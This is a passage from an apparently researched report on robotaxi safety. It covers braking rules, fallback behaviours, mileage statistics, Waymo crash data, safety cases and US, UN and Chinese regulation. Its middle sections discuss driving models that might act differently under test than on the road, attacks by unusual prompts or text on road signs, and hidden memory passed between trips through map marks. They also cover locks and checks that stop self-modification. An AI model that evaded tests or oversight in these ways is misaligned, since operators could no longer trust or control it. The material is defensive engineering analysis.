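Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap. If a car at the same speed cuts in 25 metres ahead of the taxi, the gap is 18 metres too short, and the rule requires braking at 4 m/s². The taxi needs to brake for only about 0.8 seconds, slowing to roughly 17 m/s, before the gap is safe again, but the driver behind may not expect the braking. A developer could have the taxi slow more gently over several seconds instead, but the guarantee would not hold during that time.

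Guaranteeing harder braking is the most effective way to shorten the gap. At 6 m/s², the gap falls to 24 metres and the lane can carry two-thirds more cars. But passengers have to tolerate that braking, and the brakes and tyres have to deliver it every time. Hasuo notes that letting the car swerve as well as brake makes the safety condition much weaker, so the car can drive closer. Mobileye would let a car cross lane lines to avoid a sudden obstacle if this doesn't cause another crash. The checker would then also have to know that the next lane was clear, so it would again depend on perception. In most city traffic, the modest delay from relying on braking alone is probably worth accepting.

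### If stopping is the danger

Robotaxis that stop in the wrong place have become a political issue. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports public scrutiny over traffic jams on July 4 and the power cut. In July, NHTSA warned about interference with emergency crews and demanded that manufacturers find a solution, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards with the same purpose.

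The engineering reply is to have several fallbacks and choose among them according to what has failed and where the car is.

| What has happened | Fallback | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The gap ahead is unsafe | Brake until it is safe, then resume | A following driver may be too close |
| The remote link is lost | Drive on to a safe place and park | Stop commands can't arrive in the meantime |
| The driving model has failed but the sensors work | Follow a stored path to the nearest safe place | The path may have become blocked |
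| Most sensors have failed | Stop in the lane with hazard lights on | The car blocks the road |
| A person may be under the car | Stay still until someone confirms that it is safe to move | The car blocks the road, perhaps for an hour |

These can conflict. Waymo wrote that its cars pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from remote staff. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump on a motorway, but the Cruise taxi was also pulling over when it dragged the woman. The last row should take priority over the rest, even when a fire engine is waiting behind the car. The fire crew can check under the car and tell remote staff if it is safe to move.

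A more capable fallback is also more complex. Braking in a straight line takes very little software, whereas reaching a hard shoulder across two lanes requires working sensors, steering, power and some prediction of other drivers. A backup that could do all this would be a second driving system, with many of the weaknesses of the first. A simpler solution is for the driving model to continually propose a route to the next safe stopping place while everything is working. The checker approves the route and stores it. If the model then fails, the baseline controller only has to follow the stored route slowly and brake for anything in the way. This would not work in a long tunnel with no shoulder, so an operator may have to exclude such roads from the operational design domain.

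## Testing that the vehicle drives well enough and lacks what it should lack

After building these limits and fallbacks, engineers still have to test that the finished car has every ability its driving requires, and that it either lacks the six dangerous capabilities in the threat model or cannot use them. They can show that the car is able to give way to a cyclist by having it do so many times in varied conditions. But observing many trips can't establish that the car is unable to rewrite its own software, because even if it hasn't done so in a million trips, it may have had no occasion to.

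### How many miles would be enough

The obvious way to test driving is to let the car drive and count what goes wrong. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is simplest if the fleet has no deaths.

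1. If the fleet's true rate is *F* deaths per mile, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *F*. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*nF*) when *F* is tiny.
2. To have 95% confidence, we rule out every rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.
3. The borderline rate is the one that makes e^(−*nF*) equal to 0.05. This happens when *nF* is about 3, so the upper bound on the death rate is 3/*n*.
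4. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1.09 per 100 million gives 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time.

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would also probably fail the test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive to support the same claim.

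| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the death rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths for a fleet about as safe as human drivers. By the same approach, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer at all, and even then the test would succeed only about half the time. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is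 no higher.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of these cars are on the road, which would make the public part of the test.

The formula also ignores everything engineers know about a car apart from its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher calls this unrealistic because nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or three times it. If the design evidence makes the higher rate 10% likely, 100 million miles without a death reduce that probability to about 0.5%. If the probability starts at 50%, the same miles reduce it only to 4%. The researcher concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence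 after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

### What the crash records show

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas, excluding freeways. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes from 2021 to 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Engadget reported this result as roughly 65% fewer crashes "last year".

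| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion about that city. Adjusting for where the miles were driven hardly changes the overall comparison. Human drivers did a much larger share of their driving in Los Angeles than Waymo did, but if they had divided their miles among the cities as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

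The hardest part was deciding which incidents to count. During those years, companies had to report even trivial contact, but human drivers don't report around half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They kept 64 of the 372 reports about Waymo's driverless cars, 25 that clearly qualified and 39 that might.

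The result depends heavily on this judgement. Counting all 372 would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, while counting only the clear cases would put it 88% below the human rate. The researchers' choice seems reasonable and somewhat cautious, since they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. They also checked their judgements against mentions of police involvement, which appeared in the reports for 68% of the clear cases but only 16% of the excluded incidents.

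Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five areas including Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, which is about three of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human figures are for surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of them.

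These choices matter most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found. Waymo concentrates on the dense streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Either choice is defensible. Waymo's injury-crash rate was much lower than the human benchmark in both cases, by 90% with its own method and 76% with theirs, but both figures rely on crash reports that Waymo itself filed.

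About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which would reduce injuries even if the driving were no better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only part of the difference in injuries.

Even with this many miles, the evidence about deaths is weak. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate implies 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, so having none is unsurprising. Waymo's total has since come close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a junction in San Francisco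 in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and a man died.

The crash counts even though the Waymo was not to blame, because the human figures include blameless drivers too. If it was the only fatal crash in those 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 per 100 million, which is below the human rate of 2.2. One more fatal crash would raise the bound to 2.3, above the human rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and there is good reason to wait for more data when a single crash could reverse the conclusion.

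None of this applies to other companies. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them because they don't publish their mileage. Waymo's figures combine many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the current version.

### What crash rates leave out

A car can cause trouble without hitting anything. Waymo's cars received 12 citations in Austin for passing school buses, with no collisions. An ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind stalled robotaxis doesn't count as a crash either. Engadget, citing TechCrunch, reports that Waymo's and Zoox's cars injured test drivers dozens of times in a year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

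Sudden braking may also affect the cars behind. Waymo reported its smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, for rear-end crashes, compared with 96% for crashes at junctions. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. These results don't show that the cars brake too hard, but a developer should measure how often they brake for no good reason.

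An average can also hide the crashes people care about most. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in January. The child's injuries were minor, so the crash counts as minor in the totals. But a regulator may learn more from it about whether the cars take enough care near schools than from hundreds of crashes that only scrape a bumper.

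The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo therefore also compares its cars' collision avoidance with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard. It can compare them in individual situations but can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

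### Testing situations instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers also use scenario tests, which put the car in a particular situation and vary the details. In one, a child might run out from behind a parked van, at different speeds and distances and in different light. The results are related to the crash rate on the road by a simple sum:

crash rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash when it does)

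Suppose a child runs out like this once in 100,000 miles, and the developer wants no more than one resulting crash in 100 million miles. The car can then crash in at most 1 of every 1,000 such situations. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 varied runs without a crash would support that limit with 95% confidence. Simulating them might take an afternoon, but encountering 3,000 such children on the road would take about 300 million miles of driving.

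The saving depends on three assumptions. The developer has to know roughly how often the situation occurs. If it actually occurs once in 20,000 miles, the crash rate could be five times as high as the developer thinks. The 3,000 runs also have to differ in ways that matter, because runs that differ only in the colour of the van are closer to one test. Finally, the list has to include all the dangerous situations, because the sum leaves out the risk from any that are missing.

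Simulated physics also has to match the road. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 12 m/s stops in 9 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs more than 14 metres, so a car that stops 3 metres short of a child in simulation would hit the child on that road. Track tests are too slow to replace simulation, but engineers can check for such errors by repeating some of the runs on a test track with a soft dummy. If the car travels farther before stopping on the track than it did in simulation, the engineers should correct the simulator and run all 3,000 cases again.

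Cameras and people are harder to simulate than brakes. A rendered street may lack the glare or dirt that confuses a real camera. Simulated pedestrians may never hesitate, change their minds or wave the car on. If the other road users follow recorded paths, they won't react when the car does something the original driver didn't do. The simulator may then produce crashes that real people would have avoided and miss crashes that the car would have provoked.

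Simulation is especially useful for studying fatal crashes, which are too rare to study on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The 82% is more informative, because much of the perfect score may come from the software not speeding or running the light, which leaves no crash to avoid.

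Past crashes by human drivers also include only the mistakes people make. A person would be unlikely to drive away from a school bus out of politeness, or to pull over with someone trapped under the car. To test for mistakes that only software makes, developers need scenarios based on the failures of automated vehicles, both their own and other companies'. Developers could share these scenarios without revealing much about their software, and it would help if regulators required them to.

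### When testers look for an ability and don't find it

Scenario tests can provide evidence that the vehicle has the abilities it needs. Testers check for dangerous abilities in a similar way, by trying to make the system use them, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that an ability is absent.

Suppose testers ask a vision-language-action model in 3,000 different ways to write a program that would break into another computer, and it never succeeds. By the 3/*n* rule, its success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the testers'. An intruder would search for the one request in a million that works. The testers may not have tried another language, text hidden in a road sign, an hour-long conversation, or a little further training.

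The system may also behave differently in a test than on the road. This doesn't require intelligence or bad intentions. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars had recognised emissions tests and cut pollution mainly during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learned model could also learn to tell a test track from a street if its training rewarded doing so.

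Testers can strengthen the evidence that the model lacks an ability by giving themselves more help than an intruder would have, including access to the weights, time to retrain the model, and the outside tools it would need. They can also measure how well they detect hidden abilities by having one team train such abilities into several copies of the model and another team search the copies without knowing which ones have them.

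Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real model has a certain ability. If the searchers find 60% of the planted abilities but nothing in the real model, the chance falls to about 4%. If they find 95% of the planted ones, it falls to about 0.6%. Planted abilities may be easier to find than ones that arose naturally, so the true chances are probably higher. Still, an operator who knows what share of the planted abilities was found can judge a failed search better than one who knows only that nothing was found.

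### Evidence from how the car is built

Engineers can avoid some of this uncertainty by examining what the driving software is connected to. If no cable or radio link connects the driving computer to the internet, it can't attack a website, however well it writes programs. This evidence covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. It depends on assumptions about the hardware and the other software, but engineers can list and inspect those assumptions.

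| Dangerous ability | Structural evidence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended network use | The only route out passes through a gateway with a fixed list of messages | No other radio, cable or diagnostic socket reaches the driving computer |
| Changing its own software | The driving software has no permission to write where the car keeps code and weights | The permissions work, and no other program writes on its behalf |
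| Planning beyond the trip | The computer erases its working memory after each trip | Nothing the software saved elsewhere comes back to it later |
| Acting against a stop command | The stop receiver cuts drive power through its own wiring | No repair or design change has connected the two circuits |

The memory entry is the easiest to get wrong. A driving model that starts each trip with a blank memory could still pass information to later trips through a log, a correction to the shared map, or a message to another car, even if nobody intended it to. If the software can mark a street as "slow" on the map and later avoids streets with that mark, it has a memory that lasts as long as the map does. Engineers therefore have to trace everything the software can write and find out what reads it.

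Structural evidence is much less useful against misleading reports, because the car has to send status reports and a false one uses the same fields as a true one. Engineers still have to compare the reports with the separate recorder's data.

For a small enough component, engineers can go further and write a formal proof, which shows mathematically that something can never happen in any situation the model covers. Take a lock that protects the car's stored software and follows three rules:

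1. When the computer starts, a short start-up program turns the lock on before the driving software runs.
2. Only a complete restart turns the lock off.
3. While the lock is on, the storage chip ignores every attempt to write to the protected area.

By rule 1, the lock is on when the driving software starts. By rule 2, if the lock is on before the software carries out an instruction, it is still on afterwards, unless the instruction restarts the computer. In that case, by rule 1, the lock is on before the driving software runs again. The lock is therefore on whenever the driving software is running, and by rule 3 the software can never write to the protected area. The argument doesn't depend on what the software is or how intelligent it is, so it holds for a six-million-parameter planner and for a model far more capable than any car needs.

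The proof assumes that the chip follows the three rules, but the real chip might not. A manufacturer may have left in a test mode that ignores the lock, or a fault in the power supply might reset the lock without restarting the computer. The proofs behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety have a similar limitation. Engineers still need physical tests to check the assumptions, but a few rules about one chip are much easier to test than everything a driving model might do.

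Proving something useful about the driving model is far harder. Nobody has a precise mathematical description of "a child about to run into the road", and a network with billions of parameters has too many possible inputs to check one by one. It makes more sense to prove properties of the lock, the gateway and the runtime checker, and to rely on scenario tests for the model.

### The safety case for SimLingo

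Someone has to combine this evidence into a safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for driving models that accept instructions in words. Its example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator.

They begin with a hazard analysis.

1. They list what the system has to do. SimLingo has five functions, which include interpreting camera images, reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
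2. They list nine driving scenarios, such as being at an intersection, overtaking and reversing.
3. They work out what could happen if a function failed in each scenario, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.
4. They add what they call safe events, which describe what should happen when the instruction is a safe one. Hazard analysis normally leaves these out.

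The safety team then arranges the argument as a diagram in a standard notation. The top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The team attaches the conditions under which the argument applies, including that SimLingo runs in CARLA, that its only sensor is a camera, and that other road users behave randomly. Below the top goal, the team places smaller goals and divides them by scenario until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

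Two of the smaller goals are that the system rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, and each has a reusable template for its argument. Both goals are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would meet the first but be useless as a taxi.

The two goals conflict. Suppose 1 instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, and the car correctly rejects 99% of those but also rejects 5% of the safe ones. In 100,000 instructions, it follows 1 dangerous instruction and refuses 4,995 safe ones. Only about 2% of its refusals are justified, so passengers will probably learn to repeat or rephrase their instructions. Testers need to find out whether the car then follows an instruction it had refused.

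The templates are useful because they make a safety team consider each scenario separately, and an instruction to speed up may be fine on an empty road but dangerous at a yellow light. However, the argument applies only in the simulator, and a developer would have to replace most of the evidence before using the argument for a real street. Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for later work.

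The procedure also has a weakness. The team must search the system's documents for suitable evidence for each of the smallest goals, and people who search for support usually find some. It would be safer to require the team to also search for a defeater, a fact that would make the argument fail, and to record what they looked for.

The goals in the SimLingo case cover what the system should do, including refusing, but not what it should be unable to do. Some of them would be unnecessary in a car with a more restricted design. If the driving system receives only a code from a short list, as in the arrangement for the cabin assistant, the team has to show that no sentence reaches the driving system and that every item on the list is safe to request. They don't have to show that the system can recognise every dangerous sentence.

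### A safety case for "the driving software cannot alter itself"

A claim that the car lacks an ability can use the same structure, but it needs careful wording. For example, "the car cannot alter itself" could mean several things. A testable version is that, while the car is in service, the driving software cannot change the code, weights or settings that it runs, on this trip or a later one. This claim applies to one version of the hardware and software, and only if nobody has physically tampered with the car. The operator can still install approved updates while the car is parked.

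| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software cannot change its stored copy | The proof about the lock; an inspection of the circuit board; failed attempts to write by testers with full control of the driving computer | A second storage chip, an open diagnostic port, or a settings file outside the protected area |
| It cannot change the copy that is running | Memory settings that make code and weights read-only; a separate processor that compares them with the approved version during the trip | A graphics processor that can write to the same memory without a permission check |
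| It cannot get another component to make the change | An update program that accepts only files signed with keys kept outside the car; a gateway with no message that starts an update | A flaw that lets a file skip the signature check, or a signing key that someone left on the car |
| Nothing it saves changes how it drives later | A list of every file that survives a restart and every program that reads it | A file of notes, a shared map, or driving data that goes into training without review |

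In the tests for the first part, the testers should have full control of the driving computer, because a capable intruder might gain it. If they tried with ordinary permissions and failed, that would show only that the software can't make the change without first gaining more permissions.

The last part is the most likely to fail, because a saved note or map entry can change how the car drives even if its weights are frozen. Retraining can have a slower effect. If the developer trains the next version on data from the cars, what the current version does affects what the next one learns. Cutting this connection completely would stop the developer from learning from mistakes, so it is better to let people choose the training data and test the new version before it goes into any car.

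The whole claim holds only if all four parts do, so if the team thinks each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the claim is wrong could be as high as 4%. A further check can limit the harm if the claim is wrong. Before each trip, a separate processor can calculate a digital fingerprint of the stored software and keep the car from driving if it doesn't match the approved one. A model with 10.5 billion parameters takes up about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a storage drive that reads 3 gigabytes a second would need about 7 seconds to read it. The check works only if the driving software can't change the approved fingerprint or the program that compares the fingerprints.

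A team that finds a defeater can sometimes narrow the claim instead of abandoning it. Suppose a tester discovers that the driving software can write to the file that records which way each camera points. The software needs this access because cameras shift slightly as the car ages. But a false entry could make the car misjudge where things are, since an error of 1 degree shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. The team could narrow the claim so that it allows the software to change only the camera angles, and by no more than a tenth of a degree from the value a technician last measured. A small separate program would enforce the limit. The largest error from a false entry at 50 metres would then be about 9 centimetres, and a car whose camera drifted beyond the limit would need to go to a workshop.

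## Approving the vehicle and controlling changes after release

A safety case covers one version of a car's hardware and software. In many countries, someone outside the company has to accept the evidence for that version before it can carry passengers. The company may want to replace the software a few weeks later, so regulators and operators need a way to decide which changes require new evidence.

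### Approval by a government, or by the manufacturer

The European Union, Britain and Japan use type approval, in which a government authority examines a design before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which NHTSA sets the standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency can investigate afterwards (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026).

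Countries that use type approval now have a common text for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must submit a safety case and show that it has a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that these procedures must cover the driving system's whole life, and that the evidence includes simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles.

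The regulation falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. Members have six months to object to a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026. The forum also adopted a parallel text under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China. Governments may adopt that text into their own law. NHTSA asked the public how the draft should influence any future American rules.

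Mutual recognition of approvals spares manufacturers from repeating the process in dozens of countries, but it lets them apply wherever the assessors are least demanding. An assessor may have to judge a model with billions of parameters largely from documents its developer wrote. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

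### Six sets of rules compared

| Rules | Evidence required | Who can take vehicles off the road | Software updates | Limit on capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Safety case, safety management system, tests | The national authority that granted the approval can withdraw it | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority | None |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer's certification; no standard yet for driving software | NHTSA, by ordering a recall or ending an exemption | No advance approval, except under the terms of an exemption | None |
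| California | A permit application describing the domain and the testing | The Department of Motor Vehicles, by suspending the permit | The company needs approval to widen the domain | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Proof that the car drives safely and legally without supervision | The transport secretary, by suspending or withdrawing authorisation | The authorised company must make sure the car still meets the test | None |
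| China | Ministry approval of the product, and local permits | The ministry and local authorities | The company needs approval to add or change automated driving | None |
| EU vehicle rules | Documents, audits and tests for type approval | National authorities, and sometimes the European Commission | Much as under the UN rules | None, though the AI Act comes closest |

California can act fastest against a single company. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Changes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 would also let it restrict the speed, operating area or size of a company's fleet, which is useful when a full suspension would be excessive.

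Britain sets the most demanding benchmark in its 2024 Act, which requires the government to write safety principles intended to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. No crash rate is known for such drivers, so assessors will need to compare the vehicle with them in individual situations. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, after smaller pilots.

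China is the strictest about updates. Since 2021, its industry ministry has required companies to get approval before adding or changing automated driving functions through an update. Mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates began to apply in January 2026, and the ministry has been preparing another for automated driving systems. The authorities also suspended permits after Baidu's taxis stopped in Wuhan.

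The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to the vehicle rules, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes those rules. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 10.5 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²³, or one-sixteenth of the threshold. The extra duties concern assessing and reducing risk, and don't limit what a model can do.

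These laws therefore let the developer decide what limits to set on surplus capability, as the technical standards do. But if a regulator accepts a safety-case claim such as "the driving software cannot write to the stop channel", the regulator can later hold the developer to it.

### Zoox applied for an exemption and Tesla did not

Two American robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals show how self-certification works when a vehicle doesn't fit the standards. Zoox first certified its own vehicle, and NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2022. Zoox argued that the agency had already recognised that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls weren't required, and that the agency could resolve any ambiguity by interpreting its rules. By Zoox's account, NHTSA insisted on an exemption. In August 2025 the agency exempted the vehicles for demonstrations and closed the investigation.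 Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that they met all the federal standards.

Zoox then applied to run a commercial service, which required an exemption from parts of eight standards, including rules on windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes. The agency accepted that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA, 2026).

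The exemption decision did not establish that Zoox's software drives well. *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (Axios, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand better performance when deciding on an exemption. The agency could compare the vehicle's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for deciding whether the software brakes at the right time.

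The exemption nevertheless gives NHTSA some control over the driving. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox must give the agency information about crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can adjust these conditions or withdraw the exemption. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations," which may expand as the technology matures.

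Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab itself and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal safety standards don't apply to the car, according to the opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) describes the order that followed, which required answers under oath. One standard requires a foot control that activates the brakes. The agency also asked whether Tesla had certified the cars with temporary controls attached, because removing them later might break a rule against disabling required equipment. The penalty for incomplete answers is up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA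 Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, so the penalty alone is a weak threat to a company of Tesla's size.

Tesla replied by its 30 October deadline. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla answered 21 questions but that the public version of its response contains no information. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* found one useful document in the public file, a 30-page guide for emergency crews. According to the guide, crews can move a Cybercab using its touchscreen after a camera on the car verifies their identification. This could help at a fire, but an impostor could try to fool the check, and the public can't judge how well it resists a forged badge.

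By early November, NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard. Tesla's best argument is that a rule about what a driver must see or press has no purpose in a car with no driver. But NHTSA has proposed amendments that would exempt such cars from some of these rules. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), for example, would drop the requirement for a gear-position display in cars without manual controls. The amendment would be unnecessary if the rule already didn't apply to these cars, although the agency might only want to remove doubt.

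So far, manufacturers have a perverse incentive not to ask permission. Zoox asked, and accepted a cap on its fleet, extra reports and conditions that NHTSA can tighten. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Tesla's engineering chief has said the cap won't apply to the Cybercab. Unless NHTSA successfully challenges the Cybercab's certification, Tesla will have avoided those conditions by not applying.

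### What a recall does

Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA's main legal tool is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the agency and owners and fix the defect for free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the company can contest in court.

A software recall can leave every car in service. Zoox's recall over heavy smoke required an update to all 105 of its vehicles. In the school-bus case, Waymo had updated its affected cars before it decided on the recall. A recall still creates a public description of the defect and makes the company legally responsible for the remedy, but it is too slow for an emergency. If a new driving model starts hitting cyclists, only the operator can stop the cars within minutes, and a state that controls the permit may act before the federal agency can prove a defect.

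### The argument over federal driving standards

The case for a federal standard is strongest where nobody now checks the driving. A pedestrian in a state with weak rules has to rely on the manufacturer's judgement and on recalls that may come only after someone is hurt. Companies would benefit too, since they could build one system for the whole country. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards. The agency's head expects standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, but a three-year project begun in mid-2026 would finish about six months after that.

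American law requires NHTSA to state the standards in objective terms, which makes them harder to write. The UN's approach lets an assessor decide whether a safety case is convincing, while a federal standard needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. A test with fixed scenarios would meet that requirement, but developers could train their models to pass it. Testers could instead draw speeds, distances and lighting at random from published ranges, which would keep the test objective but make it harder to memorise.

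Industry mainly objects to prescriptive rules, which specify equipment rather than results. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) argues that many standards assume the hardware of the 1970s and 1980s and can block safer designs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, wants performance-based standards for the same reason. NHTSA's proposed brake rule takes this approach. According to Just Auto, it would no longer require a manual brake control in vehicles that only software can drive, but would keep the limits on stopping distance.

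This objection is convincing for pedals and mirrors, but it doesn't show that regulators should leave driving software unregulated. A rule could set a time limit for obeying stop commands, for example, without specifying what kind of model drives the car.

A national standard could also make some places less safe. Federal law generally bars a state from keeping a standard that differs from the federal one for the same aspect of vehicle performance. If Congress or NHTSA replaced what the agency calls a "patchwork" of state rules with a weak national standard, California might lose protections it already has. A federal standard would therefore need to leave states the power to suspend a service that endangers people.

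### Rules for cybersecurity and updates

Two older UN regulations govern how a manufacturer protects and changes a vehicle's software. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its security management system, and the certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle, monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

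Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must record which software each vehicle has, protect updates against tampering, and work out before each release whether the change affects anything an authority approved. If it does, the authority has to consider extending the approval. A vehicle whose update fails must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024. They don't bind American manufacturers at home, where NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

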